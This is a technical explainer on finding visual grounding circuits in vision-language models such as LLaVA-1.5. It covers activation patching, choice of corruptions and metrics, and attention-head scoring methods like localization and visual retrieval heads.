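# Finding visual grounding circuits in vision-language models with attention-head analysis, feature attribution and sparse autoencoders

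## Visual grounding inside a vision-language model, and what a circuit is

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so it can answer a question about a photograph. To do this, some part of the network has to connect the words to the right region of the picture, which researchers call visual grounding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. To explain grounding, they look for which components, out of a thousand or more, make this connection and how their output reaches the answer.

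Anyone can investigate this in an open-weight model, because its developers publish the numbers that make it up and an experimenter can read or overwrite any of them mid-computation. Much of the work uses LLaVA-1.5. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by connecting an existing image encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna) through a very small network. It is now old and fairly weak, but researchers keep studying its internals because it is about as simple as a vision-language model can be.

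### One image and one question in LLaVA-1.5

Take a photograph of a bedroom with a cat on the bed, and the question "What is on the bed?"

The preprocessing code makes the photograph square and scales it to 336 × 336 pixels. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes padding it to a square, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping it. The choice affects which vectors cover the cat, so anyone who wants to find them has to check whether their copy of the code pads or crops.

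The encoder divides the square image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its 24 layers let all the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch on the cat's ear also carries information from other patches. CLIP's training matched whole images with whole captions, so it did not directly reward the encoder for keeping precise locations.

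The projector, a two-layer network, then maps each vector into the space the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version uses 1,024 numbers per patch before projection and 5,120 after. The projector outputs one vector per patch, and these 576 vectors are the image tokens.

The language model receives the image tokens and the question tokens as a single sequence. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In this kind of model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the question is. All the selection that depends on the question happens at the text positions, when they attend back to the image. At the last position, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary,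 and "cat" should get the highest score.

Other models change how many image tokens there are and what each one covers. InternVL-3.5 cuts a large image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, adds a thumbnail of the whole image, and merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token, which leaves 16 × 16 tokens per tile. The cat then appears twice, in the thumbnail and in the tiles. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object's tokens from the thumbnail alone, the model's accuracy at locating the object fell by 36 points; when they removed them from both, it fell by 61. Gemma 3 compresses more, pooling each 4 × 4 block of patches into one token, for 256 tokens per image. The original Qwen-VL used a resampler, a network that condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors, so a token need not correspond to any one place in the image. Cross-attention models, such as BLIP, keep the image out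 of the text sequence and use separate attention layers, where the text supplies the queries and the image encoder's output supplies the keys and values. The next few paragraphs define these terms.

### Inside a layer

Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it, the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP layer. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

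$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the residual vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

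$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that writes the result back into the stream. Suppose there are only three earlier tokens, one each on the cat, the pillow and the wall, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cat token's value vector makes up about two thirds of what the head carries to position $i$.

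Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and $W_O$ determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. A map of the weights $\alpha$ over the image therefore shows where a head reads, but not what it moves or whether that is useful. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

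The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It uses a matrix to expand the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and uses another matrix to shrink the result back to the original size. The numbers in the expanded vector are the neurons. Because the layer never mixes positions, any information about the cat at the answer position must have arrived through attention heads. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for studying heads.

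After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The final vector is a sum, so the logit of "cat" splits, apart from a rescaling step, into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't give them a single label such as "cat" by finding what the images that activate them share. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons in the CLIP encoder used by LLaVA-1.5 that fire for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. The study scored each neuron by how similar the images that activate it are. The best original neuron scored 0.01, while the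 best units of a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of directions) scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the dictionary's type and size. The gap probably overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the score rescales each neuron's activation to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron that is mildly active on every image is scored on nearly all pairs of images. Still, when people were shown two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time about which set was more uniform.

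The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties, or features, than it has neurons, so each neuron may have to help represent several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present together, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

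The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each neighbour appears active at cos 72° = 0.31 even though it is absent. The two directions on the far side get values of −0.81, which a nonlinear function removes by setting negative numbers to zero. Interference of 0.31 is tolerable if features are rarely active together, but it would swamp the signal if the features were common. Large networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one in which far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

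If that is right, the meaningful unit is a feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, and each neuron lies partly along many such directions. The case is even clearer for the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because one could rotate them all, adjust the matrices that read and write them, and have a model that behaves identically. Elhage, Hume and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of the result from toy models carries over to real networks.

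### Three meanings of grounding

Papers on grounding circuits use "grounding" to mean any of three different abilities.

**Writing a box.** In referring expression comprehension, the model gets a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt on the left" and has to return a rectangle around the right man. RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with such phrases, is the standard test, and LLaVA-1.5's training data included it. The score is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. By convention, a predicted box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. For example, suppose both boxes are 100 × 100 pixels. If the prediction is 30 pixels too far right, the overlap is 7,000 pixels and the union is 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54 and the box counts as correct. If it is 40 pixels off, the overlap is 6,000 and the union is 14,000,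 so the IoU drops to 0.43 and the box counts as wrong. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use a stricter measure, the average of the success rates at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

**Answering from the right region** means that the model says "cat" because of the cat's part of the image, rather than guessing because beds often have cats on them. The model isn't asked for a box. Neo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing image tokens with an average token, using photographs in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered it. When they replaced the tokens on the object and those right next to it, an average of 33 out of 576, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had named it before. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in 2% of cases. Replacing only the tokens strictly on the object, about 13, had this effect in 33%, so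 a fair amount of the information is in tokens just outside the object's outline.

**Tying a word to a patch.** The logit lens takes an image token's residual vector at a middle layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final output, and lists the words with the highest logits. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the resulting probabilities to identify the word the model associates with each patch. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens inside a plate decode to nothing informative in LLaVA's early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Nobody trained the model to do this, and the results are inconsistent. Neo and colleagues found the correct class word at only 23.7% of an object's positions, even in the best layer for each image, and at 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. The words can also be misleading.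 In one example from *LatentLens* (2026), the logit lens yields "potato" for a token that a different decoding method reads as "couch", presumably because the unembedding matrix is built to predict what comes next.

A component can serve one of these abilities and not another. Kang and colleagues turned the attention maps of just three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B into bounding boxes and scored 86.5% on the RefCOCO validation set, against 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to write boxes. This shows that those heads attend to the right place, but not whether the model's own written answers depend on them. By contrast, Neo and colleagues found number words, perhaps a count, on background tokens of a photograph of apples, and replacing those tokens left the model's description unchanged.

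The clearest separation between naming objects and locating them comes from Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who shuffled all the image tokens before the language model received them. LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rate at writing bounding boxes fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its success rate at naming the objects rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. The ten most important heads for each task had only two in common. The tasks are not independent, though, since removing the most important heads for naming also makes the boxes much worse. The researchers' interpretation is that the model identifies an object and then locates it. Anyone who looks for "the grounding circuit" without specifying which ability they mean could find either set of heads.

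### Circuits, and three claims one can make about a component

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) treats the whole model as a graph, in which each node is a component and each edge carries one component's output into another's input. It then searches for the edges that matter to the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour it reproduces on its own.

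Putting a head in the circuit requires more evidence than its being active when the cat is there. Suppose two heads, A and B, both attend to the cat, and consider three ways the answer might depend on them. The experimenter runs the model on the photograph with the cat and on the same photograph without it, and can copy a head's output from either run into the other (activation patching).

| How "cat" depends on the heads | Copy A from the cat run into the no-cat run | Copy A from the no-cat run into the cat run |
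|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No "cat": A is not sufficient | "Cat" is lost: A is necessary |
| Needs either A or B | "Cat" appears: A is sufficient | "Cat" stays: A is not necessary |
| Uses B only | No effect | No effect: A is merely correlated |

According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Sufficient here means sufficient with the rest of the network in place, which is much weaker than sufficient alone. The survey also notes that a successful probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

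The table's first two rows are adapted from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), and both cases can occur in real models. The first row describes a later head that depends on an earlier one, and the second describes a backup head that does the same job as another. In the second case, an experimenter who tests heads only by corrupting them one at a time would find neither A nor B, and would wrongly conclude that the model names the cat without using either.

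Researchers look for such circuits with three families of methods, which work on different units. Attention-head analysis measures where each head attends, then removes or patches its output. Feature attribution uses gradients to estimate every component's contribution to the output at once, and ranks heads, MLP layers or tokens by that estimate. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders work on features, which are learned directions meant to separate what the model represents in superposition.

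## Choosing the task, the image pair and the measure

Before searching for a circuit, a researcher has to choose a question for the model, a pair of inputs to compare, and a number that measures the answer. Each choice changes which components the search finds. This is easiest to see in activation patching, but it applies equally to the faster gradient-based methods because they estimate the results of patching.

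### The three runs

Take the bedroom photograph again, together with a copy that has no cat in it. To test one attention head, an experimenter runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the photograph with the cat and save the head's output.
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it the photograph without the cat and record how strongly it still favours "cat".
3. **Patched run.** Give it the photograph without the cat again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Everything after that head runs as usual.

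If "cat" becomes more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted one, the head's output carries information the model can use to answer. The experimenter then repeats the third run for every other head, for a total of 1,024 patched runs per image pair in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It usually takes less compute to patch the whole residual stream at each layer first, then patch single heads only at the layers where that had an effect.

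The experimenter also has to decide which token positions to overwrite. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used image pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and patched one layer in each of nine models. Overwriting only the text positions changed 0 to 2% of the answers. Overwriting only the image positions had 97 to 101% of the effect of overwriting all positions in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. Someone who patched only the text positions would wrongly conclude that nothing at that layer affects the answer.

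A patch that fails because of a bug gives the same result as patching a component that doesn't matter. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore check that the overwriting code runs, that zeroing each location changes at least one answer, and that restoring every vector at the earliest possible point brings back the clean answer. Both runs must also have the same number of image tokens, which isn't automatic in models like Qwen2-VL, where the count depends on the image's size.

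### Restoring a component or corrupting it

Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether it is necessary. The first method also tends to favour late components over early ones.

Suppose a head in layer 20 uses information about the cat from earlier heads. Its output saved from the clean run already reflects what those heads did, so restoring it can bring back "cat" even though the earlier heads are still processing the wrong photograph. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the result of such restorations as a cross-section of the circuit. Inserting corrupted outputs into the clean run is better at finding every step in the chain, provided no backup head compensates.

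For whole blocks of tokens, the two directions can be the same experiment. Bhutani and colleagues compared clean photographs with blurred, noisy or darkened copies. Inserting the corrupted image vectors into the clean run at layer 15 leaves the model with corrupted image vectors and clean text vectors. Restoring the clean text vectors in the corrupted run produces the same combination, so the model gives the same answer. "The image tokens are no longer necessary at layer 15" and "the text tokens are sufficient at layer 15" are therefore one finding. This holds only when the patch covers the full residual stream at all those positions, so for a single head the two directions remain separate tests.

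### A question with one right answer

"What is on the bed?" is a natural question, but it is hard to use for patching because "a cat", "a pillow" and "blankets" may all be correct. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept only prompts with one-word answers. They also used a template for each task, so that a given position always held the same kind of token, and checked that the models scored well above chance. These restrictions are sensible, but limiting answers to one word rules out asking the model for a bounding box.

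The model's answer on the clean image also has to be correct, because restoring a component from the clean run pulls the model towards that answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that this happens even when the answer names an object that isn't in the image. Bhutani and colleagues therefore kept only cases that the model got right on the clean photograph and wrong on the degraded one.

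The wording of the question also affects how often a model reports an object that isn't there. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 about objects that had been erased from photographs. When asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cat in the image?", the models wrongly reported the object in 56 to 70% of cases. When asked to list the objects from a fixed set of categories, they did so in 27 to 45%. The researchers used the list for most experiments but yes-or-no questions for patching, because a model can list objects in any order, which spreads probability over many possible next words and makes the differences between runs too noisy.

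### Corrupting the image

**Gaussian noise** doesn't require a second photograph. The experimenter can add it to the pixels, as *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) did with 500 images, or to the image tokens after the encoder. Noise added to the tokens doesn't affect the encoder, so it can only reveal components in the language model. Liu and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the tokens, which reduced accuracy on yes/no questions to chance. The question and the token positions stay the same, but every image vector becomes unlike any the model was trained on.

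The best evidence that this matters comes from a text-only model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In the normal run, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended to "John", which was now the correct answer. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered all of the lost performance after the swap but only about half after the noise. The earlier heads therefore looked half as important under noise, because the noise had disrupted more than the information it was supposed to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence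 tentative.

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) found a similar disagreement with images. In BLIP and LLaVA, noise identified only the last MLP layer as important, while pairs of real photographs also identified early and middle layers. They conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier studies had found middle layers important. Those studies give a reason to distrust noise, but they don't establish which result is right. The amount of noise also matters, because with slightly too little, a model can sometimes still answer correctly.

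Experimenters can remove part of an image by replacing its tokens with **an average embedding**. Schaumlöffel and colleagues averaged image tokens over the ImageNet validation set and used the result to replace every token that overlapped the object. LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rate fell from 35.3% to 5.9% at writing bounding boxes and from 58.1% to 19.4% at naming objects. Replacing the same number of random tokens barely changed either rate. The average keeps the embedding values in their usual range, but real photographs hardly ever produce a whole region of identical vectors.

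It also leaves traces of the object in the neighbouring tokens. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object reduced naming to 11.3%, and replacing a second ring reduced it only slightly further, to 10.6%. The model probably guesses some of the remaining names from the rest of the scene.

Bhutani and colleagues used a related method, taking the replacement vectors from a plain gray image of the same size. They corrected for questions the model can answer without the image. Suppose 40% of the correct answers remain correct with the gray vectors inserted at the start, and 70% with them inserted at layer 10. The share of image-dependent answers that remain correct at layer 10 is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

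**A different photograph** keeps the model on normal inputs, but patching then traces everything that differs between the two. Nikankin and colleagues picked a random other prompt with a different answer. Golovanesky and colleagues matched the photographs more closely, for example a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, though the backgrounds still vary. For the cat, the choice of second photograph determines what the experiment can find:

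| Second photograph | What differs | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| A dog where the cat was | Identity | Components that carry what the object is |
| The same cat at the other end of the bed | Location | Components that carry where it is |
| The same bed with no cat | Presence, identity and location | All of these, mixed together |
| An unrelated photograph | Nearly everything | All of these, plus components for background and layout |

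A head that only tracks location would not show up in the first row, no matter how important it is for writing a box. Narrow changes are therefore good for working out what a component does. Checking a complete circuit requires changes that cover everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

**Inpainting** produces the third row by erasing the object and filling the hole with plausible background. Golovanesky and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to change one property of a photograph, and got patching results very similar to those from real pairs. *V-SEAM* (2025) likewise edits attributes, objects or relations before patching. The edited images look much like ordinary photographs, but the generator sometimes leaves artefacts, such as extra fingers on a hand. More seriously, erasing the object leaves the bed in the image, so the model may still predict "cat".

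### The object-removed photographs

Schaumlöffel and colleagues dealt with this guessing by building a filtered set from the validation photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with outlined and labelled objects. They corrected errors in the labels, then dropped objects covering less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image, and images with a side shorter than 200 pixels. They also required that the queried category appear only once, because "the cat" has two valid boxes in a photograph of two cats. This left 6,403 annotated objects in 3,560 photographs.

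They then erased each object and filled the gap with LaMa, an inpainting network. (The paper later describes the inpainting model as diffusion-based, which LaMa is not, so anyone reproducing the set should check the code.) A pair passed if the model identified the object in the original but not in the inpainted copy. Only 2,248 objects, in 1,720 photographs, passed for all three models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL-3.5-8B.

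The filter is necessary because LLaVA may also guess "cat" when the bed is empty. The clean and corrupted runs then give the same answer, so a patch has nothing to restore and every head looks unimportant, even though some heads may well have carried information about the cat in the clean run. The false-positive rates above suggest that this would happen often.

The filter favours objects that can't be guessed from the scene and that even the weakest model can recognise, so heads found on this set may matter less for predictable objects, such as a computer mouse next to a keyboard. LLaVA-1.5-7B's reported baseline for naming objects is 58.1%, but it would be 100% if the researchers had filtered with the same list question and then tested on the filtered set. Either the filter used a different question or the token-replacement experiments covered more objects.

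Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 images from the set to patch individual heads. They argue that the yes/no question's bias towards "yes" does no harm there, because they compare two versions of the same image. The comparison does remove a constant bias, but if the model is already confident of "yes" on the inpainted copy, the gap between the runs is small, which makes the score noisy.

### Logit difference, indirect effect and total effect

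For a one-word answer, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{cat}) - \text{logit}(\text{dog})$$

The indirect effect of a component is how much patching it changes this number, and the total effect is the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

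Suppose Δ is 6 with the cat and −2 with a dog in its place, and patching one head's activation from the cat run into the dog run raises Δ to 0. The indirect effect is 2 and the total effect is 8, so patching this head recovers a quarter of the gap.

The choice of wrong answer affects which heads contribute to the logit difference. A head that boosts all animal words equally adds nothing to the difference between "cat" and "dog", but it does add to the difference between "cat" and "pillow". If the second image is a photograph of a dog, "dog" is the obvious wrong answer, but with noise the experimenter has to pick one.

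Logit differences suit transformers because each component adds a roughly fixed amount to Δ, whereas the effect of that amount on probability depends on where Δ starts. With only two possible answers, raising Δ from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "cat" from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The probability measure missed a head known to suppress the answer, which the logit difference detected. Accuracy is even coarser, because a head that contributes a lot may never change the top answer by itself.

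The logit difference can also mislead. In the example above, suppose a patch breaks the model so that every word gets about the same logit. Δ rises from −2 to 0, and the patch appears to recover a quarter of the gap even though it restores no information about the cat. Checking whether "cat" became more probable would catch this.

### Scoring a box

The answer to a bounding-box task spans several tokens. For example, [0.31, 0.42, 0.58, 0.77] gives two opposite corners as fractions of the image's width and height, and is 21 tokens long if each character is a token and spaces are ignored. Schaumlöffel and colleagues score the whole answer by teacher forcing, which means feeding in the correct answer token by token and recording the probability the model gives each correct next token. They summarise these probabilities with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability.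 Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

They then calculate the mediation fraction, where "base" is the photograph without the object and "source" is the one with it:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

If the perplexity is 40 in the base run, 24 in the patched run and 8 in the source run, the mediation fraction is (40 − 24) / (40 − 8) = 0.5. A value near 1 means restoring the head closes nearly the whole gap, and a value near 0 means it has almost no effect. A negative value means the patch made the correct answer less likely. The fraction can exceed 1 if the patched run does better than the source run. *Where To Look?* (2026) notes the same possibility for a similar fraction it uses to study vision encoders.

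As with probabilities, the fraction depends on the scale. In this example, using the logarithm of perplexity would give 0.32 instead of 0.5. It is safer to compare heads scored in the same way than to read 0.5 as "half the mechanism".

The score also has to exclude the fixed syntax. In the example box, only the eight digits after the decimal points give the cat's position. The brackets, commas, zeros and points are the same for almost any box, and the model predicts them with near certainty whether or not there is a cat. Suppose the perplexities of 40, 24 and 8 apply to those eight digits, and the other 13 tokens each have a probability of 1. Including all 21 tokens changes the perplexities to 4.08, 3.36 and 2.21, and the mediation fraction from 0.5 to 0.39, even though nothing about the head has changed. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore mask the fixed tokens.

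Even with masking, perplexity doesn't measure how far the predicted box is from the correct one. It counts both decimal digits of a coordinate equally, although a wrong first digit moves an edge by roughly a tenth of the image or more and a wrong second digit may move it by only a hundredth. Teacher forcing also gives the model the correct first corner before it predicts the second. The highest-scoring heads are therefore worth testing by letting the patched model generate its own box and measuring the IoU.

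## Scoring attention heads by where they look

Reading attention weights takes much less compute than patching each head in turn, because a single run gives the weights of every head. Three groups of researchers have used these weights to rank heads by how well they attend to the right part of an image. To test the top-ranked heads, one group derived bounding boxes from the heads' attention maps, another removed the heads, and the third redirected their attention.

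All three rankings can find only heads that attend directly to image tokens. A head that moves information between text tokens, or binds an attribute to its object at those tokens, would score near zero even if the answer depends heavily on it.

### Localization heads

Kang and colleagues wanted heads whose attention maps pick out the object that a phrase refers to. Their search doesn't need to know where the object is. It selects heads that put a lot of attention on the image and concentrate it in one place:

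1. **Record the attention.** Give the model an image and a phrase, such as "the cat on the bed". For each head, save the weights from the last text token to the image tokens. The last token is the only one that can use the whole phrase. Leave out the first two layers, which tend to work differently from the rest.
2. **Keep the heads that attend to the image.** Add up each head's weights over all the image tokens, and average this attention sum over 1,000 samples from the RefCOCO training set. Sort the heads by their average and put the threshold where the curve bends most sharply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the threshold is 0.24, so a head has to put at least 24% of its attention on the image.
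3. **Measure how concentrated the attention is.** For each sample, calculate the spatial entropy (defined below) of each remaining head's map.
4. **Count.** In each sample, select the ten heads with the lowest entropy. A head's selection frequency is the share of the 1,000 samples in which it is among those ten.

To get the spatial entropy, arrange the 576 weights in their 24 × 24 grid and mark every patch whose weight is above the mean. Then group the marked patches that touch, including at corners, into connected components. If component $n$ contains $|C_n|$ patches, the entropy is

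$$H = -\sum_n p_n \ln p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

If the 16 marked patches form components of 12, 3 and 1 patches, their shares are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625, so the entropy is 0.22 + 0.31 + 0.17 = 0.70 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If all 16 formed a single component, the entropy would be 0. The paper's appendix gives the range as 0 to 1, but its formula can give higher values, such as 1.10 for three components of equal size. This doesn't affect the selection, which only ranks heads, but it could affect a fixed cutoff.

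The entropy doesn't depend on where the component is. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on one patch in the corner of the bedroom photograph and spreads another 0.1 evenly over the other 575 patches. The mean weight is about 0.001 and each of the other patches gets about 0.0002, so only the corner patch is marked. The entropy is then 0, the best possible score, and the attention sum of 0.6 is well above the threshold, so the head passes both tests even though it barely attends to the cat.

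Counting over many samples partly deals with this. When Kang and colleagues instead used the same two criteria to choose three heads separately for each image, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on the RefCOCO validation set fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. Presumably many heads produce a compact map for one image by accident, but few do so for most images. Counting can't exclude a head that attends to the same useless patch every time, though. Such a patch might be an attention sink, a token that draws attention whatever the question. Gandikota and Bau (2026), who reimplemented the method in *Gaze Heads*, describe an extra filter in the method's released code that drops heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image. A search on another model may need a similar filter for the positions of that model's sinks.

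*Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (2026) compares each head's average attention entropy when the predicted box is poor with its average when the box is accurate, and selects the heads with the largest difference. A head that always attends to the same corner has the same entropy in both cases, so it is not selected. The method requires correct boxes to compare the predictions against.

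Kang and colleagues checked their ranking afterwards against the objects' true outlines. They marked the above-average patches in each head's map and measured the IoU between those patches and the object's outline. Among heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, those selected more often tended to have higher IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model tested. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two top-ranked heads are heads 24 and 13 of layer 14. The top three stayed the same when they changed the threshold, or selected from one to fourteen heads per sample instead of ten.

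To turn the maps into a box, the researchers smooth the maps of the top three heads with a small Gaussian filter, add them together, mark the patches above the mean and draw the tightest rectangle around the largest marked region. This produced the 86.5% on the RefCOCO validation set mentioned earlier. Choosing heads by both attention sum and entropy works much better than using either alone. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the combination scored 87.2%, compared with 23.9% for attention sum and 31.3% for entropy. Three heads also worked better than one or five. When the researchers passed the boxes from LLaVA-1.5-7B to a segmentation model and measured how well the resulting outlines matched, they got a score of 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five.

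Kang and colleagues report that when LLaVA-1.5-7B writes its own boxes on RefCOCOg, a version of the test with longer phrases, only 2.9% are right, compared with 82.3% of boxes read from its heads. They suggest that the heads give only indirect support when the model generates text. However, 2.9% is surprisingly low for a model trained on data that included RefCOCO boxes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured 35.3% on other photographs with a stricter score, so part of the gap may come from the prompt or from how the researchers read the answers.

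### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, chose their scoring method by what happens when the top heads are gone. They started from retrieval heads, a small group of heads in text-only models that carry the relevant words from a long document to the answer. Several groups had proposed scores for finding such heads, and Park and colleagues noticed that most of the scores have the same form. For head $h$ and sample $s$:

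$$\Theta_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{t \in Q} \Phi_{j \in K}\big[\alpha_h(t, j)\big]$$

Here $\alpha_h(t,j)$ is the head's attention from token $t$ to token $j$. $K$ is the set of tokens the model should be reading, which for grounding means the image tokens whose patches overlap the correct box. The head's final score combines $\Theta_h(s)$ over all the samples. This leaves three choices:

- **Which tokens to score from ($Q$).** They can be the tokens of the prompt, which specify the object, or the tokens of the output, where the model writes the box.
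- **How to combine attention over the region ($\Phi$).** One option is to add up the attention on all the tokens in $K$. The other is to give 1 if the single most-attended token is in $K$, and 0 otherwise.
- **How to combine samples.** One can average the scores, or count how often each head ranks near the top.

Suppose a head attends from three output tokens to the cat's image tokens with total weights of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, and its most-attended token is on the cat in the first and third cases. Averaging the total weights gives a score of 0.20, while taking the fraction of cases where the most-attended token is on the cat gives 0.67.

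Park and colleagues scored heads on 200 samples from the RefCOCO validation set and tested the model on the other 8,611. To mask a head, they set its output to zero before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The model then outputs a bounding box, which they score at the conventional IoU threshold. Their preferred score sums the attention from output tokens to the region and averages it over samples. They call the top-ranked heads visual retrieval heads. The table shows accuracy after masking 20 heads selected with that score, then with versions that each change one part of it.

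| RefCOCO accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads masked | 86.1 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| 20 random heads | 86.0 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Top 20, preferred score | 7.5 | 20.4 | 8.8 | 32.0 |
| Top 20, scored from prompt tokens | 7.7 | 51.1 | 15.8 | 45.7 |
| Top 20, scored by most-attended token | 8.1 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 64.0 |
| Top 20, ranked by selection frequency | 8.0 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 37.6 |

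Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens to score from matters most and that the other two choices matter little. The results with ten heads masked are good evidence for this, since scoring from prompt tokens instead of output tokens leaves accuracy 20 points higher on average across the four models, and the other two changes each make an average difference of at most 2 points. The evidence is less clear with 20 heads masked, where scoring from prompt tokens leaves accuracy 13 points higher on average, but scoring by the most-attended token leaves it 11 points higher, mostly because of InternVL3.5. Some results go the other way. Masking five heads in Qwen2.5-VL reduces accuracy to 56% when the heads are chosen from prompt tokens, compared with 79% when they are chosen from output tokens.

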